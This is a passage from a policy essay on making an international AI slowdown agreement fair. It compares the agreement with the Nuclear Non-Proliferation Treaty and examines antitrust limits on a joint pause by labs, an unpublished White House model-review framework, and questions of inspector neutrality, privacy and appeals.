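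A slowdown can hurt a country that has no frontier lab and did not cause the danger, because its hospitals and companies would wait longer for better models. The country could also lose access to models altogether. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the US government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by putting them under export controls. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had spent years planning for foreign governments to cut off access to models, according to *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026). Guaranteed access to models that the inspectors had cleared would give such countries a reason to support an agreement.

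### Two classes of state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best historical test of whether states will accept an openly unequal agreement. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards to verify that they comply.

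In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help them develop it are supposed to do so. Article VI also commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

Before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was finished, West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. In response, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to let the IAEA inspect American civilian nuclear sites. These inspections could show almost nothing about compliance, because the United States could legally make bombs elsewhere, but they made the burden more equal. An AI agreement might include some inspections for the same reason.

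India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh later called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rules, so it could buy civilian nuclear technology without joining. Countries that had given up the option of nuclear weapons could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so.

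The disarmament promise has no deadline. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have them and China is building more. The treaty's original term was 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely alongside new promises, including one to work for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which hasn't been achieved. By agreeing to the extension, the states without weapons gave up their best leverage, the threat to let the treaty lapse. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

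Yet the NPT has about 190 members, and nearly all of them have kept their promise not to build a bomb. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme partly explain this, and a state without nuclear weapons also benefits when its neighbours don't have them. The treaty's success seems to have kept it going despite lasting resentment that it divides states into two classes.

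Belfield proposes an "NPT for AI", in which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This improves on the NPT's 1967 cut-off because a country's status would depend on its conduct. Access to imported chips would matter less to China as it made more of its own. An agreement that let only today's frontier labs continue large training runs would repeat the 1967 cut-off. China would again be among the privileged countries, and countries such as India and Brazil would complain.

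### Rules written by a few labs

Smaller AI companies have a similar complaint about the leading labs. The day after Amodei's September essay, Gomez accused these labs of wanting a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them and setting the pace of progress under an exemption from competition law.

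Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three credit-rating agencies whose ratings could be used in its rules, without publishing how others could qualify. The agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they graded, later gave top ratings to mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

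The rating agencies are the better comparison, because they were outside evaluators too. But opening the market wouldn't necessarily have helped. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that ratings had become less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the other two. When companies choose and pay their own evaluators, competing evaluators can win business by being lenient. Gomez has an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes with the labs he criticises, but that doesn't make him wrong about procedure.

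American antitrust law may forbid the labs to coordinate. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without considering the reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement of this kind. If each lab decides for itself to pause, the legal risk is small because the labs have made no agreement. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

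Verification makes the legal problem worse, because the notifications, checks and penalties for defection that make a pause credible to rivals are also evidence of an agreement between the labs and of its terms. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is therefore probably much safer legally than the verified joint pause it would prefer.

A safety defence might fail even if a court were willing to weigh the benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by engineers that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks judges might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

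Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief had confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. A court might find that the statements don't prove an agreement, because companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

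The Trump administration has been hostile to an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

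Felstead's preferred solution would also partly answer Gomez's objection. If Congress required labs to stop at defined capability thresholds, the labs would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Smaller companies could testify against a bad rule, and voters could remove the people who passed it. Congress could also write an agreement with China into law, which would presumably protect the labs in the same way. But Felstead sees no sign that Congress will act soon.

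### The unpublished review framework

Government involvement doesn't guarantee a fair procedure. Under the executive order of June 2026, officials wrote a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. They finished it by 1 August and showed it to selected companies but didn't publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology.

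More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest labs because smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the previews, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). However, Forlini reported that some smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that officials also planned to exempt lower-cost open models. The exemption could be fair if those models are less dangerous, but outsiders can't check the reasoning without the text.

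The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of the government's "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the reviews. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). To withhold it, the government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents.

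Supporters of closed or hurried rule-making have three replies, one of which is urgency. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves far faster than political institutions, and that in four years it went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is a good reason to begin with temporary rules, but it isn't much of a reason to keep a finished document secret for months.

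Security is another argument for secrecy. A lab could train its model to pass a published test, and a description of a dangerous weakness could help attackers. But officials could keep test questions secret and still publish which models they review, on what legal basis and how a company can object. Publishing the legal basis seems unlikely to help an attacker.

The remaining reply is that a government, unlike a group of labs, answers to voters. Altman said he would welcome federal safety standards, according to ABC News, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objects that approval queues would handicap the United States against China, and that AI is "too powerful to centralize", as Fortune (2026) reported. Voters also can't judge a standard that hasn't been published, and Beijing would have trouble telling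 whether Washington applied it equally to American and Chinese models.

### Inspectors, privacy and appeals

Inspectors need to be neutral towards companies as well as countries. An agreement could ban them from working for a lab's competitors for, say, two years after inspecting it, and pay them during that time. Sending the same mixed team to both countries would make it harder for either side to claim the other got gentler treatment.

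Whole-lab inspection would expose employees' messages and perhaps their keystrokes to a foreign government. Labs should at least tell staff in advance what inspectors can read, and exclude medical, family and union matters. Both governments would have to promise not to use the material to prosecute people or recruit spies. Inspectors could hardly verify that promise, so they should collect as little personal information as possible.

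Users' conversations are at risk too. Suppose a data centre handles ten million conversations a day and checkers re-run 3,200 of them at random. Each conversation has only a 0.032% chance of being picked, but someone who has one every day has an 11% chance of being picked at least once in a year. This is acceptable only if the re-running stays inside the sealed room described earlier. Many users would also live in countries outside the agreement, whose privacy laws might forbid re-running their conversations even there. For some questions, checkers could use the anonymous reports Belfield suggests, which show whether a chip is in use but nothing about the work itself.

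Publishing findings lets users, smaller labs and other countries judge whether inspectors treat everyone alike. But a premature accusation could wreck a company's share price or start a diplomatic crisis. The inspectors could regularly publish the number of inspections and their verdicts, but name a site only after its owner has had a chance to reply.

Some verdicts will inevitably be wrong, and in the earlier example about one in nine reported violations was false. Suppose an appeal panel clears 80% of the honest sites that inspectors report, but also 10% of the cheating ones. About 97% of the remaining reports would be right, but the share of cheats caught would fall from 77% to 69%. Each side could appoint one panel member, and the two sides could agree on a third. The disputed work should stay suspended during the appeal, because otherwise a lab could use up a 14-day waiting period by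 arguing.

### Rules that change with the gap

An unequal rule is easier to accept if it ends when the reason for it does. An expiry date stops emergency powers from becoming permanent and gives the weaker party a chance to renegotiate. But cheating becomes more tempting as the expiry date approaches, so the parties should decide on renewal well before then. The NPT is reviewed every five years, which would be far too slow for AI. Reviews every six months would suit it better, with the old limits staying in force until each review is finished.

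The agreement could give heavier obligations to every lab whose models pass a certain level of capability, instead of naming the United States or China. If a Chinese lab took the lead, its obligations would then grow without a new negotiation.

Defining the level by distance from the leader would work badly. By Raschka's measurements, a rule covering labs less than 90 days behind the best model would have applied to the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November but not a month later, though its model hadn't changed. A fixed score on an agreed test would avoid this.
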